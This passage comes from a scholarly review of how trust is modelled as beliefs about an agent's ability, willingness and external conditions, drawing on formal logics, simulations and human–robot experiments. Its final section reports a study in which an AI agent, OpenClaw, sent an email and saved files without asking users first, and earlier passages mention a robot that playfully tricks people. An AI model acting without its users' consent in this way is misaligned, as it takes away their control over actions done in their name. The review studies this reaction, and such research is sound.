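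The definition above covers trust in an action here and now, which Herzig and colleagues call occurrent trust. People also trust sellers from whom they want nothing at the moment. For this, Herzig and colleagues define dispositional trust, in which the goal is only one the trustor might have some day and the three beliefs are conditional. The belief about willingness becomes

$$B_i\,Henceforth\,(\kappa \rightarrow Intends(j,\alpha)),$$

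where $\kappa$ describes the circumstances in which $j$ would intend to act. For the seller, $\kappa$ might be that they believe the buyer has ordered and paid, or that they expect punishment for not delivering. Capability and power have conditions of their own.

Two versions of $\kappa$ are especially useful. In one, $j$ intends to act whenever $j$ believes that $i$ wants it. In the other, which Herzig and colleagues call obedience, $j$ intends to act whenever $j$ believes there is an obligation to act. One could naturally express a nurse's respect for rules by setting $\kappa$ to "the nurse believes the doctor has authorised the drug". The missing signature then affects the nurse's intention without making the injection impossible.

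Herzig and colleagues prove that dispositional trust becomes occurrent trust once the trustor has the goal and believes that all the conditions hold. But dispositional trust may never become occurrent, because it does not require that the conditions can all hold at the same time. For example, a seller who can post parcels only on weekdays but is willing to do so only at weekends would still count as dispositionally trusted. They show how to fix this by also requiring that the trustor not rule out having the goal while all the conditions hold.

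A more serious limitation is that beliefs in this logic have no degrees. Someone who believes each of three things also believes all three together, however much the small doubts about each add up. For the nurse with a probability of 0.8 for every condition, a manager might reasonably say they believe each condition holds, yet the chance that all three hold is only about a half if they are independent. Castelfranchi and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing plausible from certain belief and defining a comparative notion of trust. This may be enough for choosing between two nurses, but it would be harder to use for deciding whether either is good enough.

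The logic is more useful for showing what a rating leaves out. Herzig and colleagues define reputation as they define trust, except that a group holds the beliefs. They compare this definition with existing reputation systems and conclude that eBay's represents neither a goal nor the seller's capability, power or intentions, and does not record the conditions under which sellers behave well. A buyer who sees a low rating cannot tell whether the seller was dishonest or the post was slow.

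### Knowledge and commitment in place of intention

A program can rarely check what another agent intends, so Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah (2023) replace intention with public commitment in *Trust Modelling and Verification Using Event-B*. They also replace belief about the agent's ability with knowledge of it. They call the result "actual trust" to distinguish it from trust based on an agent's record.

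Their example is a driverless delivery vehicle. It may have completed all its earlier deliveries and still be unable to make the next one because its battery is low. Its record is evidence of a general ability, but whether the groceries arrive tonight depends on what it can do now. Another vehicle nearby may have a full battery but already be committed to a different delivery, so the customer cannot assume it will come just because it is able to.

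Actual trust has three levels, each stricter than the one before:

- The vehicle is able to deliver 5 kg of groceries. This does not extend to picking up passengers.
- The customer also knows what the vehicle can do. Another customer who has never heard of it does not trust it, even though its abilities are the same.
- The vehicle is also committed to making this delivery for this customer.

Salehi Fathabadi and Yazdanpanah write these levels in Event-B, a mathematical method for building a model in stages and proving that each stage preserves certain properties. One such property is that no agent is both trustor and trustee for the same task. Such a proof shows that the rules for recording trust are consistent, but not that any vehicle will keep its commitments.

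Their case for using commitments is partly practical and partly ethical, since giving everyone full access to an agent's intentions would conflict with privacy and with the usual practice of hiding a program's internal workings. The drawback is that commitments don't always match intentions. A nurse may promise to give an injection without intending to, or may already be on the way to give it without having promised. But a commitment, unlike a private intention, gives the customer grounds for complaint if the groceries never arrive.

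Akintunde, Yazdanpanah and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Specification of Actual Trust in Multiagent Systems*, turn the idea into a fuller logic that covers groups. In essence, agent $i$ trusts a group $\Gamma$ to bring about $\varphi$ if

$$K_i\,\langle\langle \Gamma \rangle\rangle X\varphi \quad \text{and} \quad \varphi \text{ is consistent with what every member of } \Gamma \text{ intends}.$$

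The first part means that $i$ knows the group has a way of bringing about $\varphi$ in the next step, whatever anyone outside the group does. The members declare their intentions publicly, and these intentions never change.

This definition has no separate term for opportunity. Akintunde and colleagues treat the environment as one more agent outside the group, so any obstacle it can create counts against the group's ability. In their example, a sender wants a receiver to acknowledge a message. If the channel blocks every acknowledgement, the sender does not trust the receiver to get one through, even though the receiver intends to send it. The sender can learn from this that the acknowledgement won't arrive, but not whether to replace the receiver or repair the channel. Castelfranchi and Falcone wanted separate beliefs to provide that kind of information.

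Requiring that the agent succeed whatever anyone else does is also very strict. If a fire alarm might interrupt the injection, the nurse cannot guarantee it, so the manager cannot trust the nurse to give it. That standard may suit a few safety-critical machines, but on most wards it would prevent the manager from trusting anyone.

Adding agents to a group can make a trustor stop trusting it. For example, if two agents intend $\varphi$ and a third intends the opposite, the trustor may trust the pair but not all three. Akintunde and colleagues use this example to show why intentions matter, since a larger group can do anything a smaller group within it can. In this case, the trustor can rely on the pair alone, because they can still bring about $\varphi$ whatever the third agent does.

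Because this logic uses knowledge in place of belief, and whatever an agent knows is true, nobody can trust a group that is unable to do the task. The logic also assumes that declared intentions are sincere, which rules out a swindler who lies about them. Actual trust is therefore a good standard for a designer who wants to verify that reliance is justified. However, it cannot describe the mistakes people make when they trust, whereas the beliefs in Herzig and colleagues' logic can be false.

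### Matching capabilities to a task's requirements

Azevedo-Sa, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Bi-directional Model for Natural and Artificial Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration*, take a different approach. They start from what the task demands. A trustee has a level $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 for each of $n$ capabilities, and the task requires a minimum level $\bar\lambda_i$ of each. The probability of success is

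$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta_i(\bar\lambda_i-\lambda_i)}}\right]^{\zeta_i}.$$

Each factor is close to 1 when the capability far exceeds the requirement, and close to 0 when it falls far short. The positive constants $\beta_i$ and $\zeta_i$ set the shape of the curve between these extremes. Multiplying the factors assumes the capabilities are independent. Azevedo-Sa and colleagues note that the product can quickly approach zero as the number of capabilities grows.

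The trustor does not know the true levels, so trust is the average of this probability over the levels the trustor thinks possible. At first, the trustor treats every level as equally likely, then changes the range as it sees the trustee succeed or fail. For a robot trustor, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues make the curve a sharp step, so that the trustee succeeds only if every capability reaches the required level. If the robot thinks a person's strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, and a task requires only a strength of 0.5, its trust is $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.4) = 0.75$.

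An online experiment tested the model on people's trust in a simulated driverless car. The 284 participants rated how much sensing and how much processing each of four driving tasks required. They then watched videos of the car succeeding or failing at three of the tasks, and after each video rated their trust in it to perform the fourth.

The model's predictions of these ratings were off by an average of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.220 for a model that estimated the similarity of tasks from the wording of their descriptions, and 0.280 for one designed to track trust in a single task. This is fair evidence that the demands of a task help explain how trust carries over to it from other tasks. But the comparison somewhat favoured the new model, because only it used the participants' own ratings of what each task required. The experiment also did not compare the product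 with other ways of combining capabilities.

Azevedo-Sa and colleagues intend "capabilities" to include qualities such as honesty and benevolence, following Mayer and colleagues' three factors. But their experiment measured only sensing and processing, and their simulations of a robot trustor used two unspecified capabilities. Willingness also fits the model poorly, because the model assumes that someone who succeeds at a demanding task is more likely to succeed at an easier one. This is reasonable for skill, but a nurse who is keen to treat difficult patients may refuse to count syringes.

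The trustee's levels also don't depend on who is asking. If you and your friend have seen the mechanic do the same repairs and agree on what the job requires, the robot version of the model gives you both the same degree of trust. It can't represent the school friendship that makes the mechanic willing to help one of you at short notice.

The model can account for some circumstances through a task's requirements. Heavy rain, for example, might raise the level of sensing that a drive demands, much as difficulty counts against a person's power in Heider's account. But the model has no term for resources or permission, and these can't be treated as requirements for more skill. No level of skill makes up for an empty drug cabinet, and a robot forbidden to hold knives would still be forbidden if its grip improved.

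As with the ABI model, the omission also distorts what the trustor learns from a failure. In the basic version of the model, a failure lowers the estimated range of every capability, except where the task required more than the trustor thought the trustee could have. If the pharmacy missed a delivery, the manager would therefore lower their estimates of all the nurse's skills and trust the nurse less with other tasks. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue in *Trust Dynamics* that a failure should not always reduce trust, nor a success always increase it, because the trustor first has to work out what caused the result.

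## Simulations: does judging hidden qualities improve the choice of partner?

A trustor never sees ability or willingness directly. The ward manager has to infer them from signs such as a certificate, a steady hand or a nurse's early arrival. Formal models combine beliefs about these qualities, but include much less about how a trustor forms those beliefs when the trustee is a stranger.

Bacharach and Gambetta (2001) call the hidden qualities *krypta* and the observable signs *manifesta*. Signs create a second problem of trust, because a swindler can display them too. In Coleman's story of the shipowner, a trainee asked how the banker could be sure who was on the telephone, since voices are easy to imitate. If the shipowner had walked into the bank, his face would have been much harder to fake.

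In Bacharach and Gambetta's analysis, a sign is safe from imitation if people who have the quality can display it easily and people who lack it would lose more by displaying it than they would gain. A nurse's uniform fails this test because anyone can buy one, while finding a difficult vein as the manager watches comes much closer to passing.

Signs can also show what kind of person someone is. A visitor to an unfamiliar town relies on a bus driver they have never met because the driver wears a uniform and sits behind the wheel.

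### A hospital of simulated doctors

In *From Manifesta to Krypta*, Falcone, Piunti and colleagues (2011) tested whether judging hidden qualities helps artificial agents choose partners. In each round of their simulation, a trustor receives a medical task and picks one of 100 doctors to carry it out.

Every doctor has hidden features with values up to 100, and belongs to two categories that limit those values. The professional category, such as surgeon or dentist, sets the range for manual skill, specialist knowledge, expertise and problem solving. The dispositional category, such as careful, distracted or reluctant, sets the range for caution, attention and availability. For example, a higher-grade surgeon's manual skill is between 85 and 100, and a distracted doctor's attention is between 20 and 40. Trustors can tell a doctor's categories from the manifesta, but they cannot see the exact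 values.

Each task requires a minimum level of several features. Removing an appendix requires a caution of 90 and an availability of 70, among other things. No doctor can meet both requirements, because the only categories that reach a caution of 90 have an availability of at most 60. The trustor therefore has to find the best compromise. If a doctor has $k$ of the required features and lacks $m$ of them altogether, the result is

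$$\text{result} = \frac{1}{1+m}\cdot\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i,$$

where $v_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ reaches the required level and gives partial credit otherwise. A dentist who removes an appendix has no surgical specialism, so $m = 1$ and the result is at most a half. The trustor's score is this result divided by the best result that any doctor in the population could have achieved. Choosing the best doctor therefore always scores 1.

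Falcone and colleagues compared six ways of choosing:

- **Random** picks any doctor.
- **Statistical** ignores the signs and goes by the average of each doctor's past results.
- **Category** goes by the doctor's professional and dispositional categories.
- **Category and experience** also uses that doctor's past results.
- **Category and conditions** also uses the circumstances in which each doctor would be working.
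- **All sources** uses categories, experience and conditions.

The last four first discard doctors whose categories fit the task badly. They then rank the others with a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network in which each belief passes a weighted amount of influence to the next. With $A$, $W$ and $E$ now standing for the strength of the beliefs about abilities, dispositions and external conditions, and $X$ for past experience, the map amounts to

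$$\text{trust} = g(I + 0.5E), \qquad I = A + 0.5W + X.$$

The function $g$ maps the total into the range from −1 to 1 without changing the ranking. A trustor that does not use experience or conditions omits the corresponding term.

Like an average, this sum can hide a missing condition. A brilliant surgeon who refuses to operate ($A = 1$, $W = 0$) gets an internal total of 1, while a surgeon with 0.6 for both gets only 0.9. This does little harm in the simulation, because its results are also averages and no doctor ever refuses a patient. The "dispositions" mostly describe how a doctor works, and only availability comes close to willingness to do the task at all.

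### What the trustors gained

The table gives average scores for a dental operation over 200 rounds. The percentages show how far circumstances could raise or lower a doctor's result.

| Trustor | No influence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Statistical | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Category | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Category and experience | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
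| Category and conditions | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| All sources | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When circumstances had no influence, a trustor who relied on categories alone achieved most of the possible improvement over a random choice. A trustor who also used experience achieved nearly all of it, because they had to try only the promising dentists and found the best of them in about 25 rounds.

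The statistical trustor also found the best dentist, but only after trying all 100 doctors, which took half the run. Its average of 0.76 is about what 100 random choices followed by 100 perfect ones would give. The category trustor never learns which dentist is best, so its lead depends on the length of the run. If nothing else changed, the statistical trustor's average would overtake the category trustor's after about 335 rounds. Going by category is therefore better for a patient choosing a surgeon once, while a hospital that sends out thousands of similar jobs could benefit from experimenting.

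The columns for stronger influence give the best evidence here that a separate belief about external conditions helps. At 20% influence, adding that belief to categories raised the score from 0.78 to 0.92, and experience was a poorer guide because a good dentist's last result might have been bad only because of circumstances. However, the trustors that used conditions knew them perfectly, and conditions could change a result by only a fifth, so none could prevent a task outright, as an empty drug cabinet might.

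Considering an additional belief can also make the choice worse. At 5%, the trustor that used all the sources scored 0.93, while the one that ignored conditions scored 0.97. Falcone and colleagues suggest that the map gave conditions too much weight when they hardly mattered.

Categories also helped less when the task did not call for exactly one specialism. For a cancer treatment that called for two specialisms that no single doctor had, the category trustor scored 0.82 and the statistical one 0.79. For an infection that called for no specialism, the scores were 0.92 and 0.84. Adding experience to categories did not raise the average for the infection, because the trustor spent about 75 rounds trying one category after another and made some poor choices.

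### How much each belief should count

The designers fixed the weights in the hospital simulation, so the trustors could not correct them. In *A fuzzy approach to a belief-based trust computation*, Falcone, Pezzulo and Castelfranchi had already used fuzzy cognitive maps to show that each belief's impact can change with the situation and the trustor's personality.

Suppose a patient at home has to choose between a human doctor and a medical machine. The numbers are made up. The doctor scores 0.9 on internal factors but only 0.4 on external ones, because of the traffic. The machine is worse at diagnosis but is already beside the bed, so it scores 0.6 on internal factors and 0.95 on external ones. If external factors count half as much as internal ones, the doctor has the higher total, 1.10 to 1.08. In an emergency the patient might count both equally, and the machine then has the higher total,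 1.55 to 1.30.

The switch could also happen without a change in the weights. A doctor who is an hour away will arrive soon enough to treat a rash but too late for a heart attack, so the emergency could instead lower the doctor's external score. A model that allows both explanations can fit almost any choice after it is made. To test the model, an experimenter would have to fix the weights before seeing what the patient chose.

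### Advantages built into the simulation

The simulated hospital has krypta and manifesta but no impostors. Every sign is genuine and points to exactly one category. If an impostor could wear a surgeon's badge, the category trustor would keep sending patients to the impostor until the last round, because it ignores results. A trustor that also used experience might detect the impostor.

The statistical trustor is also a weak baseline, and Falcone and colleagues call it naive. It tries everybody once, even after it has found good doctors, and it cannot see the badges. A fairer comparison would be an agent that sees the badges and learns which ones go with good results, without any theory of abilities and dispositions. Falcone and colleagues mention similar agents that Burnett, Norman and Sycara built in 2010, which form stereotypes from their past dealings. If such an agent did as well as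 the category trustor after a few rounds, the category trustor's advantage would come more from seeing the badges than from beliefs about what lies behind them.

Another gap, more important for the three-part division, is that every trustor that uses categories judges dispositions as well as abilities. Without one that judges abilities alone, the scores cannot show how much the separate belief about dispositions contributes.

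The design is also somewhat circular. The simulation calculates each doctor's results from a list of abilities, dispositions and conditions, then gives some trustors beliefs about the same list. It can show that such beliefs help when behaviour has separate causes, and how large the benefit is compared with the burden of trying everyone, but not that nurses or computer programs work this way. If a single trait such as conscientiousness made doctors both skilled and willing, a trustor could do just as well with a single score for each doctor. Falcone and colleagues took the features and their ranges from common sense, not from data about doctors.

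### When strangers keep arriving

Experience with an agent is useful only if the trustor meets that agent again. In *Reasoning with Categories for Trusting Strangers*, Venanzi, Piunti and colleagues kept the hospital setting but replaced some of the 100 doctors every five rounds. The task was to treat chickenpox, and the simulation made female doctors 10% better at it than male doctors, but the trustors did not know this. One new kind of trustor grouped its past results by traits such as sex and used them to update its view of each category.

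With a fixed population, the trustor that combined categories with experience of individual doctors did best. When a fifth of the doctors changed each time, it scored 0.93, the same as the trustor that learned about traits. When two-fifths changed, its score fell to 0.87, while the trait-learning trustor's stayed at 0.93. The plain category trustor's score also held steady, but about 10% lower, because it never learned to prefer women.

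Sapienza, Falcone and Castelfranchi (2015), in *The Positive Power of Prejudice*, argue more generally that trust in categories becomes more valuable as the population grows and as trustors know less about each individual. Venanzi and colleagues' results support the claim about knowledge, but they don't test the claim about population size because their population always had 100 doctors.

The trustor that learned to prefer women was right only because the designers had made women better. Outside a simulation, a manager might draw the same conclusion from a few unlucky cases. If the manager then stopped choosing men, they would get no more evidence about them, so the mistake could last indefinitely. Even a true difference between groups is weak evidence about a particular man, who may be better than most of the women. The score measures only the trustor's results, not the harm to good doctors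 whom nobody chooses.

### Able agents that do not deliver

In *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust?*, Hübner, Lorini and colleagues (2009) removed beliefs from a trustor one at a time, a comparison missing from the hospital example. They used a standard test for trust models in which programs compete to value paintings for simulated clients. Each program knows some eras better than others and must ask its rivals for opinions, but the rivals may lie or fail to answer. Accurate programs attract more clients and earn more money.

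Hübner and colleagues' program, based on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, calculates the strength of two beliefs about each rival. The first is that the rival will answer, and its strength is the share of past requests that the rival answered. The second is that the rival's opinion will be good enough to be useful, and its strength depends on the rival's past accuracy for that era and on whether the rival seems sincere. Trust is the lower of the two values, provided that the first is above 0.9 and the second above 0.5. Against the four best programs from a 2008 contest, the program finished in the second-place group.

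The main comparison used four versions of the program: one with both beliefs, one with only the belief about accuracy, one with only the belief about answering, and one with neither. The other players were four honest programs, one cheat and two "lazy" programs, which claimed to be experts but did not answer when asked. The version with both beliefs earned the most on average over 10 runs. After about eight steps, it rarely asked the lazy programs for anything. The version that judged only accuracy kept asking them as often as it asked the honest ones.

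This is more direct evidence that judging skill alone is not enough, but a detail of the program explains much of the result. A rival's accuracy score doesn't change when it fails to answer, so a lazy rival keeps its good standing. A single score that counted silence as a complete failure would also have dropped for lazy rivals, without a separate belief about willingness.

Keeping two beliefs could still work better than that single score when tasks vary. The program keeps one record of whether each rival answers requests, but a separate record of the rival's accuracy for each era. Several unanswered requests about one era therefore lower its trust in the rival for every era, whereas a few poor valuations lower it only for the era they concern. This makes sense if laziness extends across tasks while expertise is limited to some of them, as often seems true of people. Hübner and colleagues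 did not test their program against a rival that used such a single score.

The belief about answering also combines being able to answer with intending to. The designers knew that the lazy programs did not intend to answer, but the trustor saw only that no opinion had arrived, as it would have if a willing program had a broken connection.

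## Experiments in which people judge a machine

The program in Hübner and colleagues' contest could detect only whether an answer had arrived. A person watching a machine work usually sees more, such as which risks it takes and how it fails, and may be able to distinguish what it can do from what it is trying to do. Yaqi Xie and four colleagues tested whether people make this distinction in the 2019 paper *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*.

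In one experiment, 400 people recruited online played a game with a simulated drone. In each round the drone could fly to one of two locations. The player either let it choose or gave up a few points to take control, and earned points if the mission succeeded. Half the players believed their partner was a robot and half believed it was another person steering the drone, but the partner was the same software in both groups.

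Each player met one of four drones, which combined high or low capability with a liking for risk or for caution. Capability determined how often the drone succeeded in the first task, which was to find targets by taking photographs:

| Weather | High capability | Low capability |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100% | 66% |
| Rain | 83% | 0% |
| Thunderstorm | 66% | 0% |

"Intention" meant the drone's attitude to risk. The drone chose the location with the higher expected utility, and a result worth $o$ had the utility

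$$U(o) = \frac{1-e^{-\alpha o}}{\alpha},$$

with $\alpha = -0.2$ for a risk-taking drone and $\alpha = 0.8$ for a cautious one. Suppose a drone is certain to find two targets in clear weather and has a 66% chance of finding three in a thunderstorm. The average number of targets is almost the same. If $o$ counts targets, the risk-taking drone values the clear location at 2.46 and the storm at 2.71, so it flies into the storm. The cautious drone values them at 1.00 and 0.75 and stays out of it.

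### What carries over to a new task

Players made five decisions in the searching task and saw how each one turned out. They then played three rounds each of mapping and firefighting without seeing any results, so they had to rely on what they had already learned about the drone.

Mapping needs the same skill as searching, which is taking photographs in various kinds of weather. But the weather is now the same at both locations, so a liking for risk no longer affects the choice. The drone chooses between making a wide, inaccurate map and a small, accurate one. In firefighting, the drone again chooses between a safer and a riskier location, but putting out fires is a different skill.

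A player with a single general opinion of the drone should change it by about the same amount in either new task. A player who keeps capability and intention apart should carry over the capability rating mainly to mapping and the intention rating mainly to firefighting. Xie and colleagues measured the average change in each rating on a scale from 0 to 1, so a smaller change means that more carried over:

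| Rating | From searching to mapping | From searching to firefighting |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Intention | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Both differences are in the predicted direction ($p = 0.02$ for capability and $p = 0.0003$ for intention), although one sentence in the paper states the intention result backwards. Xie and colleagues found that ratings of overall trust changed by about the same amount in both tasks, as one would expect if each new task affected a different part of the player's opinion. Measuring only overall trust would not have revealed this difference between the tasks.

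However, the difference for capability is small, and the questions changed with the task. Players rated the drone's liking for risk in the searching task, but risk played no part in the choice of map. Some of the larger change in "intention" may therefore come from the change in questions.

Players could also tell the drones apart. They rated the capability of the better drones at 0.52 on average and that of the worse ones at 0.29. At the end, they picked a description of their drone from four options. In the group that believed it was a robot, between 53% and 70% picked correctly, depending on the drone. Players had some help in judging intention, since an example screen shows an 80% chance that the partner will pick location A.

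The cautious drone with low capability caused the most confusion. Among players who believed a person was steering it, 53% took it for the cautious drone with high capability and only 25% described it correctly. Xie and colleagues suggest that it succeeded more often because it chose the safer locations. A nurse who leaves every difficult patient to a colleague may have an excellent record for the same reason. An agent's choice of tasks affects the evidence of its ability, so a trustor can't always judge the two independently.

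### The decision to delegate

Among players who believed their partner was a robot, those who gave higher ratings for capability ($C$) and risk-taking ($I$) also reported more overall trust. The best-fitting equation was roughly

$$\text{trust} = 0.21 + 0.42\,C + 0.18\,I.$$

Xie and colleagues then took the part of each trust rating that this equation did not predict, called the residual $R$, and used it with the other ratings to explain whether the player let the drone decide. Let $Q$ be 1 if the player personally preferred the riskier location (or, in mapping, the more accurate map) and 0 otherwise. If $p$ is the probability of delegating, then for a typical player

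$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 1.36 + 0.94\,C - 1.80\,I + 2.46\,R - 2.35\,Q + 3.99\,Q I.$$

The last term matters most for understanding intention. For a player who rates capability at 0.5 and has no residual trust, the equation gives these probabilities of delegating:

| Player prefers | Drone seems cautious ($I = 0.2$) | Drone seems risk-taking ($I = 0.8$) |
|---|---|---|
| The safer location | 0.81 | 0.60 |
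| The riskier location | 0.48 | 0.77 |

Players delegated more readily to a drone whose attitude to risk matched their own. Two players could therefore agree about a drone's skill and habits but disagree about whether it was worth relying on.

This is good evidence that people consider a machine's aims as well as its skill. It is not evidence about willingness in the ordinary sense, because no drone ever refused a mission or gave up halfway. A liking for risk is a disposition to do the task in a certain way. The players' choice was like the ward manager choosing between a nurse who hurries and a nurse who double-checks, when both are willing to give the injection.

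Players did not judge external conditions separately either. Weather featured heavily in the game, but the capability question asked whether the drone was excellent at finding targets "in all weather conditions", which mixes skill with circumstances. Both equations add the ratings without testing whether capability and intention interact, so they can't show whether players treated each one as necessary.

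### What overall trust adds

Xie and colleagues conclude that people combine their estimates of a machine's capability and intention with their overall trust in it when deciding whether to delegate. They compared models using AIC, a score that rewards close fit and penalises extra terms, where lower is better. The score rose by 84 when they left intention out of the model, by 39 without capability and by 37 without residual trust. It rose by 82 when overall trust was the only rating in the model. A user may therefore still make bad decisions about particular tasks if a designer corrects only their general level of trust.

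The contribution of residual trust is harder to reconcile with the three-part account. If trust consists of beliefs about ability, willingness and external conditions, nothing should be left over once the trustor has reported all of them. But these players reported only two beliefs, and one of those was not quite willingness. Some of the remainder could be beliefs about external conditions, which they weren't asked to report. Some could also be beliefs about ability that the question failed to capture. For example, a player who thought the drone was hopeless in storms but reliable in sunshine would disagree that it was excellent in all weather, and still sensibly let it fly on a clear day.

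The order of the questions suggests that the decision to delegate may have influenced the trust rating, rather than the reverse. In each round, players first decided whether to delegate and only then rated their agreement with the statement that they trusted the drone to perform the task autonomously. That is very close to asking whether they would delegate, and people who have just handed over control may report more trust to be consistent.

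Residual trust might also reflect the person more than the drone. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) found in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* that people delegated more when they believed more strongly that an AI system would be accurate, and that people with more general trust in automation also delegated more. This general trust resembles what Mayer and colleagues call propensity to trust. It may explain less in the drone experiment, because the statistical model gave every player a personal baseline.

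Feelings may also affect trust. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, a 2025 study of a questionnaire on trust in AI, found that affective trust was a separate factor from competence, perceived risk, and a combination of benevolence and integrity. A player might like the drone, or feel uneasy about it, for reasons not covered by questions about its skill or its attitude to risk.

Research on trust between people at work leaves a similar question open. Colquitt, Scott and LePine combined 132 samples in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* and found that perceived trustworthiness and propensity to trust helped to predict behaviour even after they controlled for trust itself. Overall trust and the judgements behind it apparently overlap, but neither makes the other redundant.

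None of this counts against the claim that an agent performs a task only if it is able, willing and externally enabled, because that claim is about the agent and its surroundings. The residual is a problem for Castelfranchi and Falcone's further claim that trust *consists of* beliefs about these conditions, but it is a mild one until an experiment measures all the beliefs properly.

Overall trust can also change without changing whether people delegate. Players who thought a person was steering the drone reported more trust and believed their partner's decisions were more like their own, but they did not delegate significantly more often.

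### Errors and choices

Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, came closer to separating inability from unwillingness. They sent 44 students on simulated military scouting missions behind a guide, which was a soldier for half of them and a four-legged robot for the rest. The guide was supposed to steer them around explosives. On each mission one exploded a few metres ahead, and the guide later gave one of two explanations. It had either failed to detect the explosive because its sensor was too weak, or chosen the quickest route despite the danger because they were losing time. Every student heard both explanations, on separate missions, and rated the guide's ability, benevolence and integrity from 1 to 5 at three points:

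| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion was the same, but the students' view of the guide's benevolence recovered after the error and fell further after the choice. They judged the soldier and the robot much the same. The guide that made the choice was still willing to carry out the mission but not to put the student's safety first, so this result too is more about the guide's priorities than its willingness to do the task.

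Ability ratings rose even after the guide admitted that its sensor was too weak. Kox and colleagues suggest that the admission worked as an apology, or that some students blamed the sensor and not the guide. One student wrote that the soldier had trusted his device, and another that the robot based its decisions on what its sensors detected. A soldier with a poor detector lacks a resource, which is an external factor, but a robot's sensor is part of the robot, so an engineer would probably call the same fault a lack of ability. People who judge a machine may therefore separate ability from circumstances differently than its designers do.

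It is less clear whether such judgements change what people do. Kox and colleagues' students were not significantly more willing to take one guide than the other on a next mission. *Red or Blue Door* (2024) describes an attempt to compare how a drone's errors and its choices affect people's behaviour. The 75 participants could follow or ignore the drone's advice in a virtual maze, but so few followed it that the researchers had to abandon their planned analysis. *A robot should compensate for its mistakes* (2025) found that a robot's moral violations reduced people's willingness to work with it again more than its errors did, but participants reported this willingness in a questionnaire, which is easier than actually working with the robot again.

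In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to drop a plastic bottle into a bin. Before each video, viewers bet two dollars either on the robot or on a coin toss. Their choice and their confidence in it gave a score from −5 to 5. On average, the score fell by 3.40 after the robot failed to grip the bottle, by 2.46 after it froze, and by only 0.67 after it put a stapler in the bin instead. However, the planned test for differences between failures narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for running several tests.

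A robot that throws away a stapler has shown that it can pick something up and drop it in a bin. One viewer wrote that they believed in its abilities but doubted that it would choose the right object. When the robot put a marker pen in a mug, some viewers thought it had disobeyed, but it could equally have misunderstood the instruction or failed to recognise the bottle. The bet can't distinguish between these explanations because it measures only whether viewers expect success. The division into ability, willingness and external permission also has no obvious place for an agent that competently and willingly does the wrong task.

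### Do people keep the judgements apart?

People's ratings of a machine's different qualities can move in opposite directions, which suggests that the ratings don't only reflect how much people like it. The clearest evidence comes from *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025), in which a robot either handed something over normally or playfully tricked the person first. People rated the playful robot slightly more competent but much less reliable, and also less ethical and less benevolent.

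Finer distinctions are less well supported. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), people's ratings of an AI system's benevolence and integrity correlated at 0.97 after correction for measurement error, so the researchers merged the two and kept competence separate. Mao, Shi and Jia (2026) found some evidence for keeping all three separate in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*. They asked 270 Reddit users about an AI assistant. Users who thought it more human-like also thought it more benevolent, but not reliably more honest or able, after the analysis allowed for how intelligent it seemed. Showing users three functions instead of one made the assistant seem more versatile but did not reliably improve any of the three trust ratings.

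Judgements of ability and of goodwill can also affect each other. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), 80 students took turns with a robot dog to search a yard for cubes that held the key to a code. Some dogs found useful cubes and others mostly failed. Some also followed the student around and did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, while others kept their distance. The dog then recommended answers to nine reasoning puzzles, and five of the answers were wrong.

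Students who had worked with an incompetent but attentive dog trusted its judgement about as much as students whose dog had been competent, and copied its wrong answers about as often. Students lost trust only in the dog that was both incompetent and inattentive. This result fits poorly with any rule that multiplies the conditions or takes the lowest, because under those rules a friendly manner can't make up for a lack of skill. But the rules describe how a trustor *should* estimate the chance of success, and these students may have been making a mistake. Some of them treated attentiveness as a sign of ability, reasoning that a dog able to sense their mood must be sophisticated. For those students, the friendly behaviour raised their belief about the dog's ability, and their separate beliefs could still combine as the rules describe.

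### Permission as a matter of character

The robots in these experiments failed, took risks or played tricks. OpenClaw's students had a different complaint, which Pochampally and colleagues call *delegation regret*: the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. After each of five tasks, the students gave ratings from 1 to 5, including these:

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
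|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the email task. Eight were also surprised when the agent saved a schedule in their folder without telling them. The students objected even though the documents were invented and the email went to a test account.

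Regret may not fully explain the low trust in the email task, because the students also rated that task the least successful. Some of them may have doubted the agent's ability to write to a professor. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, so the email may have been the first time they saw the agent do something with effects outside the computer.

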